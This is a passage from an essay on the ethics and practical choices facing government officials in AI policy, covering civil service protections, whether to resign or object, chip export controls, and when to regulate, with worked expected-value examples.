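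### Job protection for career staff

The risk an official takes by objecting depends partly on how easily a superior can dismiss them. Most career federal employees can appeal against dismissal to an independent body. In 2026 the administration took that right away from about 8,000 of them by moving their posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career.

Trump first tried to reclassify career policy posts near the end of his first term, under the name Schedule F. Biden reversed this, and Trump revived the plan on returning to office. The detailed rule from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, took effect on 9 March 2026 and covers career posts that involve making or advocating policy. OPM lists "democratic responsiveness" among the rule's aims. On 3 June Trump signed the order that applied it, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted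 Service*, and agencies had a week to reclassify people, according to Defense One (2026).

The government can now dismiss these 8,000 or so employees without giving a reason. Nearly all of them hold the top ordinary grade of the civil service, GS-15, and they include the heads of policy offices, according to Michigan Public's *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026). The career official who decides how to write an export rule is therefore at greater risk of dismissal than the junior analyst who checks the figures. The total is far below the roughly 50,000 employees the administration first planned to reclassify, as Bednar (2026) pointed out in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, but more may be reclassified later.

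The new category also weakens protection for whistleblowers. The law that forbids retaliation against federal employees does not cover posts of a "policy-determining" or "policy-advocating" character (Congressional Research Service, 2026). OPM's rule requires agencies to write their own policies against retaliation instead. According to Defense One, complaints from people in these posts now go to their own agency's general counsel rather than to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent investigator. The general counsel is also the lawyer for the people accused, so even a fair-minded one has a conflict of interest.

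Courts may yet change this. The Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, and an association of federal employees and retirees sued over the plan in February 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* still listed the case as ongoing in July 2026. According to Protect Democracy's *Nonprofit groups file amended complaint in suit to preserve merit-based civil service*, their lawyers have since widened the suit to cover the June order, which they warn may be only a first wave.

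Staff outside the new category are not entirely safe either. The administration has dismissed some career employees by arguing that the president's executive power under Article II of the Constitution overrides civil service law. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman rejected the argument, saying that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation’s constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In early December another judge let an immigration judge challenge a similar dismissal (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). George Chuzi, a lawyer for dismissed employees, thinks the recent rulings will help others who received similar dismissal letters, and sets out the case in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*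 (2026). Higher courts could still disagree, and even a favorable ruling does little for the policy an employee was trying to protect if it comes a year after the dismissal.

### Comply, object, report or resign

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of how people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave ("exit") or try to change it from within ("voice"). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and more willing to speak up. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it might actually leave. But if leaving is very easy, the people who care most about quality go first, and the organisation loses the critics who were most likely to improve it.

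An AI testing centre fits this pattern closely. Its best evaluators can get well-paid jobs at AI companies within weeks, so managers have a reason to listen to them. A centre that ignores its evaluators can lose all the good ones in a year, and the remaining staff may not know enough to see what is wrong with a test.

Officials should comply with most decisions they disagree with. An official who would have chosen a threshold 20% lower, or a different deadline, has no special claim to get their way, and superiors soon stop listening to someone who contests everything. The case for objecting is stronger when the mistake would be hard to reverse or when the superior seems unaware of an important fact.

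An internal objection works best when it is made in writing, before the decision, and offers an alternative. An official might write, "This exemption would leave out two of the five companies we are worried about, and here is wording that keeps them in," which gives a busy secretary something to use. Some governments also have formal routes for objecting. The US State Department has had a Dissent Channel since 1971, through which diplomats can send disagreements to senior officials. In Britain, the top civil servant in a department can refuse to approve spending that they think is poor value until the minister gives a written instruction. The government normally publishes the instruction, so the minister still decides but has to take responsibility openly.

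The law defines whistleblowing more narrowly than most people expect. American law protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be evidence of a breach of the law, gross mismanagement or waste, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Disagreement with a lawful policy does not count by itself. An evaluator who thinks 30 days is too short to test a model has a policy disagreement, but one whose superior tells Congress that a model passed a test it had failed probably has something to report. They can go to an inspector general, to Congress or, if the law still covers their post, to the Office of Special Counsel. Classified findings may go only to people authorized to receive them, and much of the June 2026 scheme is classified. Someone in that position should talk to a lawyer who knows this field before disclosing anything.

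Resigning ends an official's part in the policy, but it changes the policy only if the government loses something by the departure or others learn from it what is wrong. Rick Piltz, who worked in the office that coordinated the federal climate reports, resigned in March 2005 and made Cooney's edits public. *The New York Times* ran the story in June, and Cooney left the White House within days. But Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck found in *Resignation in Protest* (1975) that fewer than one in ten senior American officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970 protested publicly. Fall's resignation, for example, came without an explanation, so outsiders could learn nothing about CAISI from it.

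### Staying to moderate a policy

Officials who stay in a government they disagree with usually say that someone worse would replace them, and they are often right. An official who persuades a department to keep incident reports in a weakened bill has done some good, though they will never get public credit for it. Officials who stay may also be there when a crisis makes their superiors want better advice. CAISI's staff could run tests for a government newly worried about Mythos because some had stayed when it was less interested.

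Critics reply that competent, well-regarded people make a bad policy easier to adopt. Whether that outweighs the improvements they secure depends on what would happen if the policy failed. Suppose that if an official leaves, a replacement will draft a weak AI testing bill that has a 50% chance of passing and would be worth 10 units. If the bill fails, Congress will try again and produce something worth 40 units on average. The expected value if the official leaves is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 units.

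If the official stays, they can double the bill's value to 20, but their reputation also makes it more likely to pass. If the chance of passing rises to 60%, the expected value is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 28, compared with 25 if they leave, so staying helps. If it rises to 80%, the expected value is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24, so staying does harm. The break-even point is 75%. But if Congress would do nothing after the bill failed, the official should stay in either case. Moderates therefore need to judge honestly what would happen if the bill failed, and they tend to be pessimistic about this because pessimism justifies staying in the job.

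James Thomson worked on Asia policy at the State Department and the White House before resigning in 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he described officials who doubted the war but kept quiet on one decision so that they would be effective on the next, and then did the same again. He called this the effectiveness trap. He also noticed that the government made its dissenters comfortable. Colleagues came to expect the same objections from the same man and listened politely, and everyone could feel that the other side had been heard. An AI safety specialist whose superiors invite them to every meeting but always overrule them may be in this position.

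Some philosophers think that weighing the good and harm of staying leaves something out, even when the result favours staying. In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), Michael Walzer imagined a decent candidate who can win an important election only by making a corrupt deal with a local party boss. Walzer thought that making the deal could be right, but that the candidate would still have done wrong and ought to feel guilty. A utilitarian would answer that if the deal was the best option, the candidate has no reason to feel guilty. The disagreement matters in practice because an official who agrees to stay silent about a dangerous exemption to save the rest of a law may have chosen well, but an official who stops feeling bad about such compromises is likely to concede more next time.

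In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams considered whether to take such a job at all. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can get a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and advance the research faster. A simple count of the consequences favours accepting. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest commitments as just one more item to weigh, when they are what his life is about.

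80,000 Hours concluded in a 2017 article, *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, that in the vast majority of cases it is a mistake to take a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even if the benefits seem larger. This is sensibly more cautious than George's arithmetic, because the harm in such cases is usually clear, while the benefit depends on the person's own forecast of their influence. Few government AI posts are like George's. An official at the Commerce Department may get one harmful task in ten, and can object to that one. The advice applies more strongly to a post whose main purpose the applicant thinks is harmful, such as building a surveillance system they hope to make less harmful.

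### Quiet resistance and the democratic objection

Some career officials neither obey nor leave, but stay and work against their superiors' wishes, often in secret. Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, calls this guerrilla government in *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006). These officials leak documents, brief friendly campaigners, lose files, or carry out an order so slowly that it never takes effect. In one of her cases, federal wildlife officials in Nevada worked with environmental groups behind their superiors' backs to get water for wetlands that were drying out. In O'Leary's account, some of these officials had seen a real danger that their superiors ignored, while others were mistaken or had a grudge.

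The democratic objection to officials quietly replacing a government's policies with their own is that nobody elected them. Voters choose a president or a government partly for its policies, and they lose that choice without knowing it. Trump makes this argument for Schedule Policy/Career, saying that job protections let a "deep state" resist his agenda, while opponents reply that the change erodes the independence of a professional workforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*. Someone can oppose Schedule Policy/Career and still accept that the complaint has some basis.

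The argument that officials should defer to elected leaders has much less force against open disagreement. An official who tells the secretary that a rule will fail leaves the secretary free to decide. Congress is elected as well, so an official who refuses a president's order to break a statute is also respecting a democratic decision. The argument applies more strongly to delay and concealment, which work only as long as the elected superior does not find out.

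It helps to imagine an opponent using the same tactic. An official who would delay an order to weaken AI testing should ask what they would think of a colleague who delayed an order to strengthen it because they believed, just as sincerely, that regulation causes deaths by slowing medical progress. If the official would be outraged by the colleague's delay, being right about the policy isn't enough to justify their own.

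Secret resistance also causes practical problems. The official cannot ask colleagues to check their reasoning, so errors go uncorrected. If superiors discover the resistance, they stop trusting everyone who shares the official's views, including those who argued openly. That would be especially damaging for AI safety specialists, who are few and easy to identify.

### Setting conditions for leaving

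Officials should decide before they start the job, or at least before a dispute, what would justify leaving, because the reasons to stay always seem strongest to the person already in the post. A condition for leaving should describe something the official could observe, allow for an attempt to put it right, and set a date by which to act, none of which "I'll leave if the place loses its integrity" does.

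Consider an evaluator who joined CAISI in early 2026 and values both accurate findings and public scrutiny. They might write down two conditions:

- If a superior changes the substance of a technical finding for a non-technical reason, I will object in writing. If nobody has corrected it within 30 days, I will resign within the next 60.
- If the centre publishes no evaluation of its own for six months, and our findings are also not reaching the agencies that could act on them, I will resign by the end of the following month.

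The second condition would have become relevant that June. Officials described the halt as a pause while agencies carried out the executive order, so an evaluator who had promised only to leave "if we stop publishing" could have spent months unsure whether a pause counted. Six months from the *Journal*'s report of 9 June is 9 December 2026. DualChem would not restart the six-month count, because Scale AI published it. But the centre was expected to keep sharing its work inside the government, and as long as it does, the condition is not met and the evaluator should stay. Someone who cares more about public scrutiny could drop the part of the condition about other agencies, and would then be due to leave by the end of January.

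The evaluator should also decide how to leave. A resignation letter that sets out the facts, within the limits of secrecy law, is more useful than a vague announcement about new opportunities. Having six months' savings makes the threat to resign credible, both to the evaluator and to others. It also helps to give the conditions to a friend outside the government who will ask on the date whether they have been met. The friend can ask this without knowing anything classified.

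People still fail to keep such promises. Institutions usually change in small steps, and each step looks too minor to resign over compared with the last. A written condition helps because it lets officials compare the present with the starting point. Officials also grow fond of their colleagues and come to depend on the salary, and those who moved across the country for the job have to think about their families.

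Hirschman identified a less obvious reason for staying. When an organisation can do great damage to the public, people who leave will still suffer from its decisions like everyone else. The worse it becomes, the more its members feel they must stay to prevent something worse still, so leaving gets harder as the case for it gets stronger. Officials who believe that AI could kill millions of people are unusually open to this reasoning, because almost any compromise looks small by comparison.

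A condition for resigning can also be wrong. An official may learn that the agency had a sound reason for a decision they had sworn to resign over, and leaving just to be consistent would be foolish. A reasonable rule is that the official may change a condition only after explaining the change to the friend who holds the list, and never in the week when a condition falls due. If the official can't persuade someone who wishes them well and has no stake in the job, they should probably resign.

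## Choosing which policy to support

Officials who stay in a post still have to decide which proposals to support, and a well-meant choice can do harm. A policy's value may depend on one fact that nobody has established. The policy may also regulate something easy to measure instead of the danger itself, rest on information from people with a stake in the result, or ignore the good that a restricted technology would have done.

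### Facts that decide whether a policy helps or harms

Nearly every policy leaves somebody worse off, so finding a drawback is not enough reason to drop one. Sam Hilton, who had worked on policy in Britain, gave the example in 2019 of a tax on land values. The tax would burden some pensioners, but a supporter can accept that harm and still think the tax good overall. Hilton was more worried about cases where a supporter can't tell whether the good effects outweigh the bad. For example, bringing in more migrants to work in technology might spread good values or dangerous technologies.

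Suppose a proposed rule would make AI companies tell several agencies how their models could help an attacker. The rule is worth 60 units if the agencies keep the reports secret and −90 if the reports leak. An official who thinks there is a 70% chance of secrecy gets an expected value of 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 90 = 15, so supporting the rule is reasonable. But if the official could first find out for certain whether the reports would leak, they would support the rule only if the reports would stay secret, and the expected value would rise to 0.7 × 60 = 42. Finding out is worth 42 − 15 = 27 units, nearly twice the expected value of supporting the rule without knowing.

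If leaks were impossible and the only doubt was whether the benefit was 60 units or 40, the official would support the rule either way, so finding out would not affect the decision. Officials with little time for research should spend it on the facts that could change their minds.

### Chip export controls

American controls on AI chips are the most prominent AI policy whose overall effect is still in dispute. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, as the Washington think tank CSIS described in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The administration also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and it tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. It reasoned that frontier AI needs enormous computation, so a country without the best chips would fall behind.

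In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The rule also covered some model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. For the next eighteen months, companies were unsure which parts still applied. Meanwhile, the government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and in June 2026 it used export law against Anthropic's models.

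The government formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in a new rule, described in law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk of smuggling. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule.

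The best evidence that the export controls slowed Chinese AI is that Chinese companies are short of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Kyle Chan, testifying to a House committee in April 2026, attributed the shortage to both the controls and a lack of capital. Weak demand is harder to accept as an explanation for the shortage at Moonshot, another Chinese developer, which stopped accepting new subscribers because it did not have enough computing power, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, which summarizes a July 2026 newspaper report.

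Chinese models have also stayed behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, estimates that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That doesn't show how large the lag would have been without the controls. The estimate may also be too low, because American companies keep some of their best models private. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, gave this as a reason to think the gap might be widening.

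The best evidence that the controls backfired comes from *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). The paper measures how often developers "forked" software projects for language models (copied them in order to modify them). Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around controls that directly limited computing power. After 2022, Chinese researchers also gave more attention to methods that need less computing power.

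Jin and colleagues say only that the controls are associated with these changes. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first controls, and OpenAI did not offer it in China, so Chinese developers had another reason to turn to models they could download. Forks measure activity, which may not produce better AI.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls hindered innovation at the firms they affected. Those firms spent more on research and filed more patents. But a firm that has lost its supplier may have to spend more on research just to replace what the supplier provided.

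Both sides could be right, because controls can take chips away and also provoke a response. Suppose China would have had 100 units of computing power without the controls, and that the controls remove 60 while smuggling and rented foreign data centres restore 15. Suppose the controls also lead Chinese factories to make an extra 10, and Chinese labs to get 30% more out of each chip. China then has the equivalent of (100 − 60 + 15 + 10) × 1.3 = 84.5 units, so the controls have slowed it. The controls backfire if the factories make more than about 22 extra units. With an extra 40, for example, China has the equivalent of 123.5.

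Whether the controls backfire therefore depends on how much Chinese chip production they have added, and how soon. Smuggling alone cannot make them backfire, because it only supplies chips that China would have bought openly without the controls, but it can remove much of their benefit. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

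The added production is probably still small. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that the equipment controls make it expensive for China to produce chips in bulk, and that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years.

After the H200 approval, Beijing reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases and use Chinese chips instead, a reaction that is harder to interpret. The Chinese government may have learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers, in which case lifting them will not restore its trust. But China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 had already made technological self-reliance a priority, so Chinese factories might have expanded anyway.

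The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, though nobody has shown by how much. An official who expects the most dangerous AI within a few years has more reason to support the controls than one who expects it in 2040, when Chinese factories may have caught up. Both officials still have to decide whether slowing Chinese AI makes the world safer.

The controls do much less to keep criminals from getting dangerous abilities. They may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they cannot stop a laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out. Since January 2026, the best downloadable models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones, by Epoch AI's measure. An official should therefore decide which aim a control is meant to serve before judging whether it works.

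### Measurable stand-ins and moving threats

A rule has to refer to something an inspector can check, and the danger itself is usually hard to check. The 2022 chip controls applied only to chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia kept the processing power of its best chip, slowed the data exchange, and sold the result to China as the H800. DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1, the models that made it famous. The H800 sales were legal but defeated much of the rule's purpose, and the Commerce Department extended the rule to cover the chip in 2023.

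The rules also controlled where chips went rather than who used them, so Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance". The November 2026 rule is closer to the real concern because it counts the computing power that Chinese customers receive. Its threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and the rule counts linked data centres together so that providers can't avoid it by splitting the work between buildings. But it is much harder to obey, because providers have to find out who ultimately owns each customer.

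A stand-in can also become inaccurate as the threat changes. Prescriptions drove the early opioid epidemic, but American prescribing peaked around 2012. By 2016, when Congress passed the first of its two prescription-focused laws, illegal fentanyl and similar drugs were killing more people than prescription opioids were. Anyone who judged progress by the number of prescriptions would have wrongly thought the epidemic was easing. The 2018 law also tightened checks on international mail, one route for fentanyl, but traffickers increasingly brought it across the Mexican border instead.

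In 2010 the maker of the painkiller OxyContin made its pills harder to crush and inject. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula later found that heroin deaths rose most in the states where people had misused OxyContin most, evidently because some users had switched to heroin, which was more dangerous.

AI rules could have the same effect. If the government made American companies refuse a wide range of chemistry questions, some users with bad intentions would turn to downloadable models that no company monitors. An official can prepare for this by asking where the activity would go if the rule worked exactly as written, and by requiring the agency to check regularly whether the stand-in still tracks the danger.

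### Information from interested parties

The people who know most about AI models and chips usually work for companies that sell them. Anthropic argues for strong chip controls, saying that democracies must lead in AI, but it also competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back. Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of inventory when the government began requiring licences for its H20 chip, so it has a reason to say that controls fail. Either company could be right. An official should ask each for data that the other side could check, and give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. Tang's warning that China may be falling behind looks like such a statement, although a Chinese company that wants more state support may have a reason to sound pessimistic.

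Interested parties may also distort officials' ideas of what the public wants. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed the most senior policy aides in congressional offices in August 2016. They got 101 replies from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. Each aide estimated what percentage of people in their member's district or state supported each of five policies: background checks on gun sales, limits on carbon dioxide, repeal of the Affordable Care Act, infrastructure spending and a higher minimum wage. The researchers compared these guesses with estimates of local opinion derived mainly from a national survey of about 50,000 people.

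The aides did badly on all five issues. Support for background checks was between 73% and 95% everywhere, yet 91% of aides underestimated it in their own area. 78% also underestimated support for carbon dioxide limits. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Aides with more experience were no more accurate, and neither were those in areas with close elections. Aides also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. Depending on the issue, the errors of aides who supported a policy differed by 17 to 36 percentage points from those of aides who opposed it.

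Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups made larger errors. To see whether contact with these groups might be a cause, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked aides to imagine receiving letters about a bill. When told the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62% of aides thought them at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a non-profit citizens' group. Only 17 to 36 aides saw each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is large.

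A second experiment provides weaker evidence. The researchers asked aides how many statements on a list were true of them, but not which ones. Half the aides saw an extra statement, that they had developed a new view of a policy after talking to a group that had given money to their member's campaign. Those aides counted 0.45 more statements as true on average, which implies that about 45% had changed their view in this way. But the margin of error runs from just below zero to almost 100%.

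The survey was small and did not test whether aides misjudge what policies do. Still, Congress had recently considered all five issues, so the aides had more chance to learn public opinion on them than they would on most AI questions. An aide should look for a poll before writing that voters won't accept an AI rule.

### Lost benefits

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology whose safety regulation did more harm than good. It kills far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that it had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. If regulation stopped the United States from building many more reactors, it may have caused more deaths than it prevented.

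People disagree about how much regulation was to blame. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which began work in 1975, approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that regulators quadrupled the inflation-adjusted cost of a plant by repeatedly adding requirements, often during construction. But growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates were high, and utilities were cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

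In a 2020 article in the journal *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the building that contains the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Soft costs and regulation overlap, since supervision costs more when a new rule makes workers wait for a redesign. South Korea's costs fell over several decades, so rising costs were not inevitable, but it also built the same designs repeatedly. Regulation probably caused a substantial part of the American increase, though less than Cohen thought.

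Officials easily overlook lost benefits because nobody can name the people who would have lived. Even a rough estimate of those benefits is better than leaving them out. Suppose a rule would delay an AI diagnostic tool by six months, and the tool would save 2,000 lives a year. The delay would mean 1,000 more deaths. To prevent that many deaths on average, the rule would have to cut the chance of a disaster that kills ten million people by 0.01 percentage points. Someone who fears catastrophe may think the rule could easily do that, but they should have to explain how.

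Careful drafting can reduce the loss. A law that classed every use of AI in insurance as high-risk, for instance, would apply the same rules to software that reads scanned forms as to software that refuses claims. Regulation can also bring benefits sooner. In 2000 Congress gave electronic signatures legal force, which helped people trust online commerce.

### Judging how risky a proposal is

Hilton's 2019 article also listed features that make a proposal more or less risky. He wrote for campaigners, researchers and donors trying to influence a government from outside, so parts of his advice need adapting for officials.

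| Factor | Hilton's advice to outsiders | What changes for an official |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Offering an idea among several is safer than pushing hard for it | Colleagues may turn a tentative note into a draft rule |
| Evidence | Data, credible experts and other supporters lower the risk | The official can see confidential data, but outsiders can't check it |
| Novelty | Copying a policy that works elsewhere is safer than inventing one | Frontier AI has few precedents, so a small trial may have to provide one |
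| Vested interests | Work out who will object and how powerful they are | The same groups may supply much of the official's information |
| The state's ability to deliver | Favour what the government does well; Hilton thought Britain good at regulation and poor at tax | The official can ask the staff who would run the scheme before anyone promises it |

The biggest difference between officials and researchers is that people act on what officials write. Hilton told researchers not to worry much about suggesting bad ideas, because most likely nobody was listening. But an official's idea can reach a minister the same day. Officials also work to deadlines they didn't choose, and a hurried proposal may be safer than the one a minister would otherwise adopt.

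Hilton warned against assuming that a low-risk policy must be a small one. A large change backed by good evidence can be safer than a small one that nobody has tried. One reader, a professional policy designer, added that campaigners kept suggesting projects costing a few thousand pounds, when the reader seldom had time for anything under £10 million.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have scored as high-risk on this list. No government had run a worldwide licensing system for AI chips before, powerful companies and friendly governments objected, and the administration that wrote it was about to leave office. The October 2022 controls were also new and cost Nvidia sales, but their core has lasted four years. A high risk score is a reason to examine a proposal more closely, but it doesn't determine whether the proposal would do good.

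### Policies that are good in all futures

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former policy director of OpenAI, recommended a more cautious approach in a 2024 essay. He looked back at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and concluded that it is better to advocate a couple of ideas that are "robustly good in all futures" than to bet on ideas designed for one particular future. He had become wary of licences for AI developers, worldwide pauses and restrictions on open models, because governments rarely give power back once they have it. He still trusted one idea, that governments should monitor what AI can do and how it affects society.

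Clark's company would have to comply with the licences he doubts, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it. "Policy is a ratchet," he wrote, and narrowly passed referendums do tend to last, which gives him some support. But he overstated the point when he guaranteed that nobody could take such powers back. The Diffusion Rule never took full effect. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but courts and later administrations undid most of the controls.

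The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. They therefore argue that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They mainly recommend building resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, through measures such as early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government.

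Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, so a government would need increasingly harsh measures to contain it. A society that relied on containment would also be very vulnerable if containment failed, for example because somebody found a much cheaper way to train models. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, by contrast, makes a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

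Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), gives officials a way to recognise extraordinary measures. A measure is more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who would not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Measures with more of these features need stronger justification. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip export controls as modest by this standard.

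*AI as Normal Technology* favours promoting competition and open models, but acknowledges that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It therefore recommends doing so cautiously and preparing to change course. It also accepts that an attacker can use a new model immediately, while a hospital or a factory might need years to adopt it. A reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that gradual effects would not make AI an ordinary technology. But it says the original paper's policy conclusions may still be correct, because avoiding delays for defenders matters more if the technology is dangerous.

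Resilience is also hard to achieve. It needs Congress to fund it and many agencies, hospitals and local governments to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is why governments have neglected resilience. An official who chooses it because it sounds moderate may be choosing the policy that the most people can block.

A more basic objection is that policies acceptable in every future may be too weak for the worst one. Suppose a monitoring programme is worth 10 units whatever happens, while a strict licensing law is worth 200 if AI turns out to be extremely dangerous and −15 if it does not. At a 10% chance of extreme danger, licensing has an expected value of 0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 15 = 6.5, so monitoring is better. At 20%, licensing is much better, with an expected value of 28. The break-even point is about 12%. An official who declines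 to estimate the probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor advise, still has to choose, and choosing monitoring alone in effect assumes that the chance is below about 12%.

Monitoring looks better if the official can add licensing later. Suppose that, if the extreme danger is real, monitoring has a 50% chance of revealing it early enough for licensing to still be worth 200. At a 10% chance of danger, starting with monitoring is worth 10 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 20, more than either policy alone. If the warning would always come too late, starting with monitoring is worth only 10. Clark's advice is therefore much stronger for an official who has worked out what finding would justify licensing and could get it passed in time.

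## Choosing when to regulate

Passing a strict law in time is difficult because the evidence for it often arrives only after the technology has spread. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can steer it easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies have invested in the technology, customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentioned an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. A law based on that finding would have missed traffic jams, smog and most road deaths.

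Collingridge didn't conclude that governments should wait. He recommended choosing policies whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to correct.

Officials who wait for better evidence may also lose the chance to act. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists have worked out, and the political mood develop more or less separately. When all three line up, often after a disaster or an election, a policy window opens. It usually closes soon, so someone who starts drafting then is probably too late. The proposal that passes is often the one that was ready, even if its sponsors designed it for a different problem. A draft does no damage until it is passed, so an official can reduce that risk by drafting early, while the technology is still unclear, and revising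 as evidence comes in.

### What a year of waiting is worth

Suppose an official can back a rule on AI testing now or in a year, and counts its effects over the next five years. The rule has a 0.5 chance of fitting the risk. If it fits, it does 10 units of good a year, or 50 in total. If it doesn't, it does 6 units of harm a year, but the government may be able to repair it after the first year, and it would then do 10 units of good a year. The total value of a rule that doesn't fit is −6 + 4 × 10 = 34 if it is repaired and −30 if it isn't.

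If the official waits a year, the evidence from that year will show what the rule should say. A fitting rule is then worth 40 over the remaining four years if the policy window is still open, and nothing if it has closed.

If the chance of repair is 0.2, acting now is worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 34 − 0.8 × 30) = 16.4. Waiting is worth 40 times the chance that the window stays open, so waiting is better if that chance is above 16.4 ÷ 40 = 0.41. If the chance of repair is 0.8, acting now is worth 35.6, and waiting is better only if the chance that the window stays open is above 0.89.

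| Chance of repairing a misfit | Value of acting now | Waiting is better if the window stays open with probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.4 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 35.6 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 42 | Never |

In the last row, acting now is the better choice even if the window is certain to stay open, because the first year is worth 2 units on average and any mistake disappears after that year.

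The example overstates the value of waiting because it assumes that a year settles everything, which it rarely does. If waiting raised the chance of a good fit only to 0.8, and a misfit still had a 0.2 chance of repair after its first year, waiting would be worth about 29 with the window open. The break-even probability would then rise from 0.41 to 0.56. The example also leaves out any disaster that the rule might have prevented during the year of waiting.

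For most laws, the chance that a mistake will be corrected is probably closer to 0.2 than to 0.8, because measures that pass tend to stay in force for decades. An agency can change its own rule much more easily. An official therefore needs to know who could correct a mistake and how quickly before deciding whether the evidence is good enough to act on.

### Rules written early

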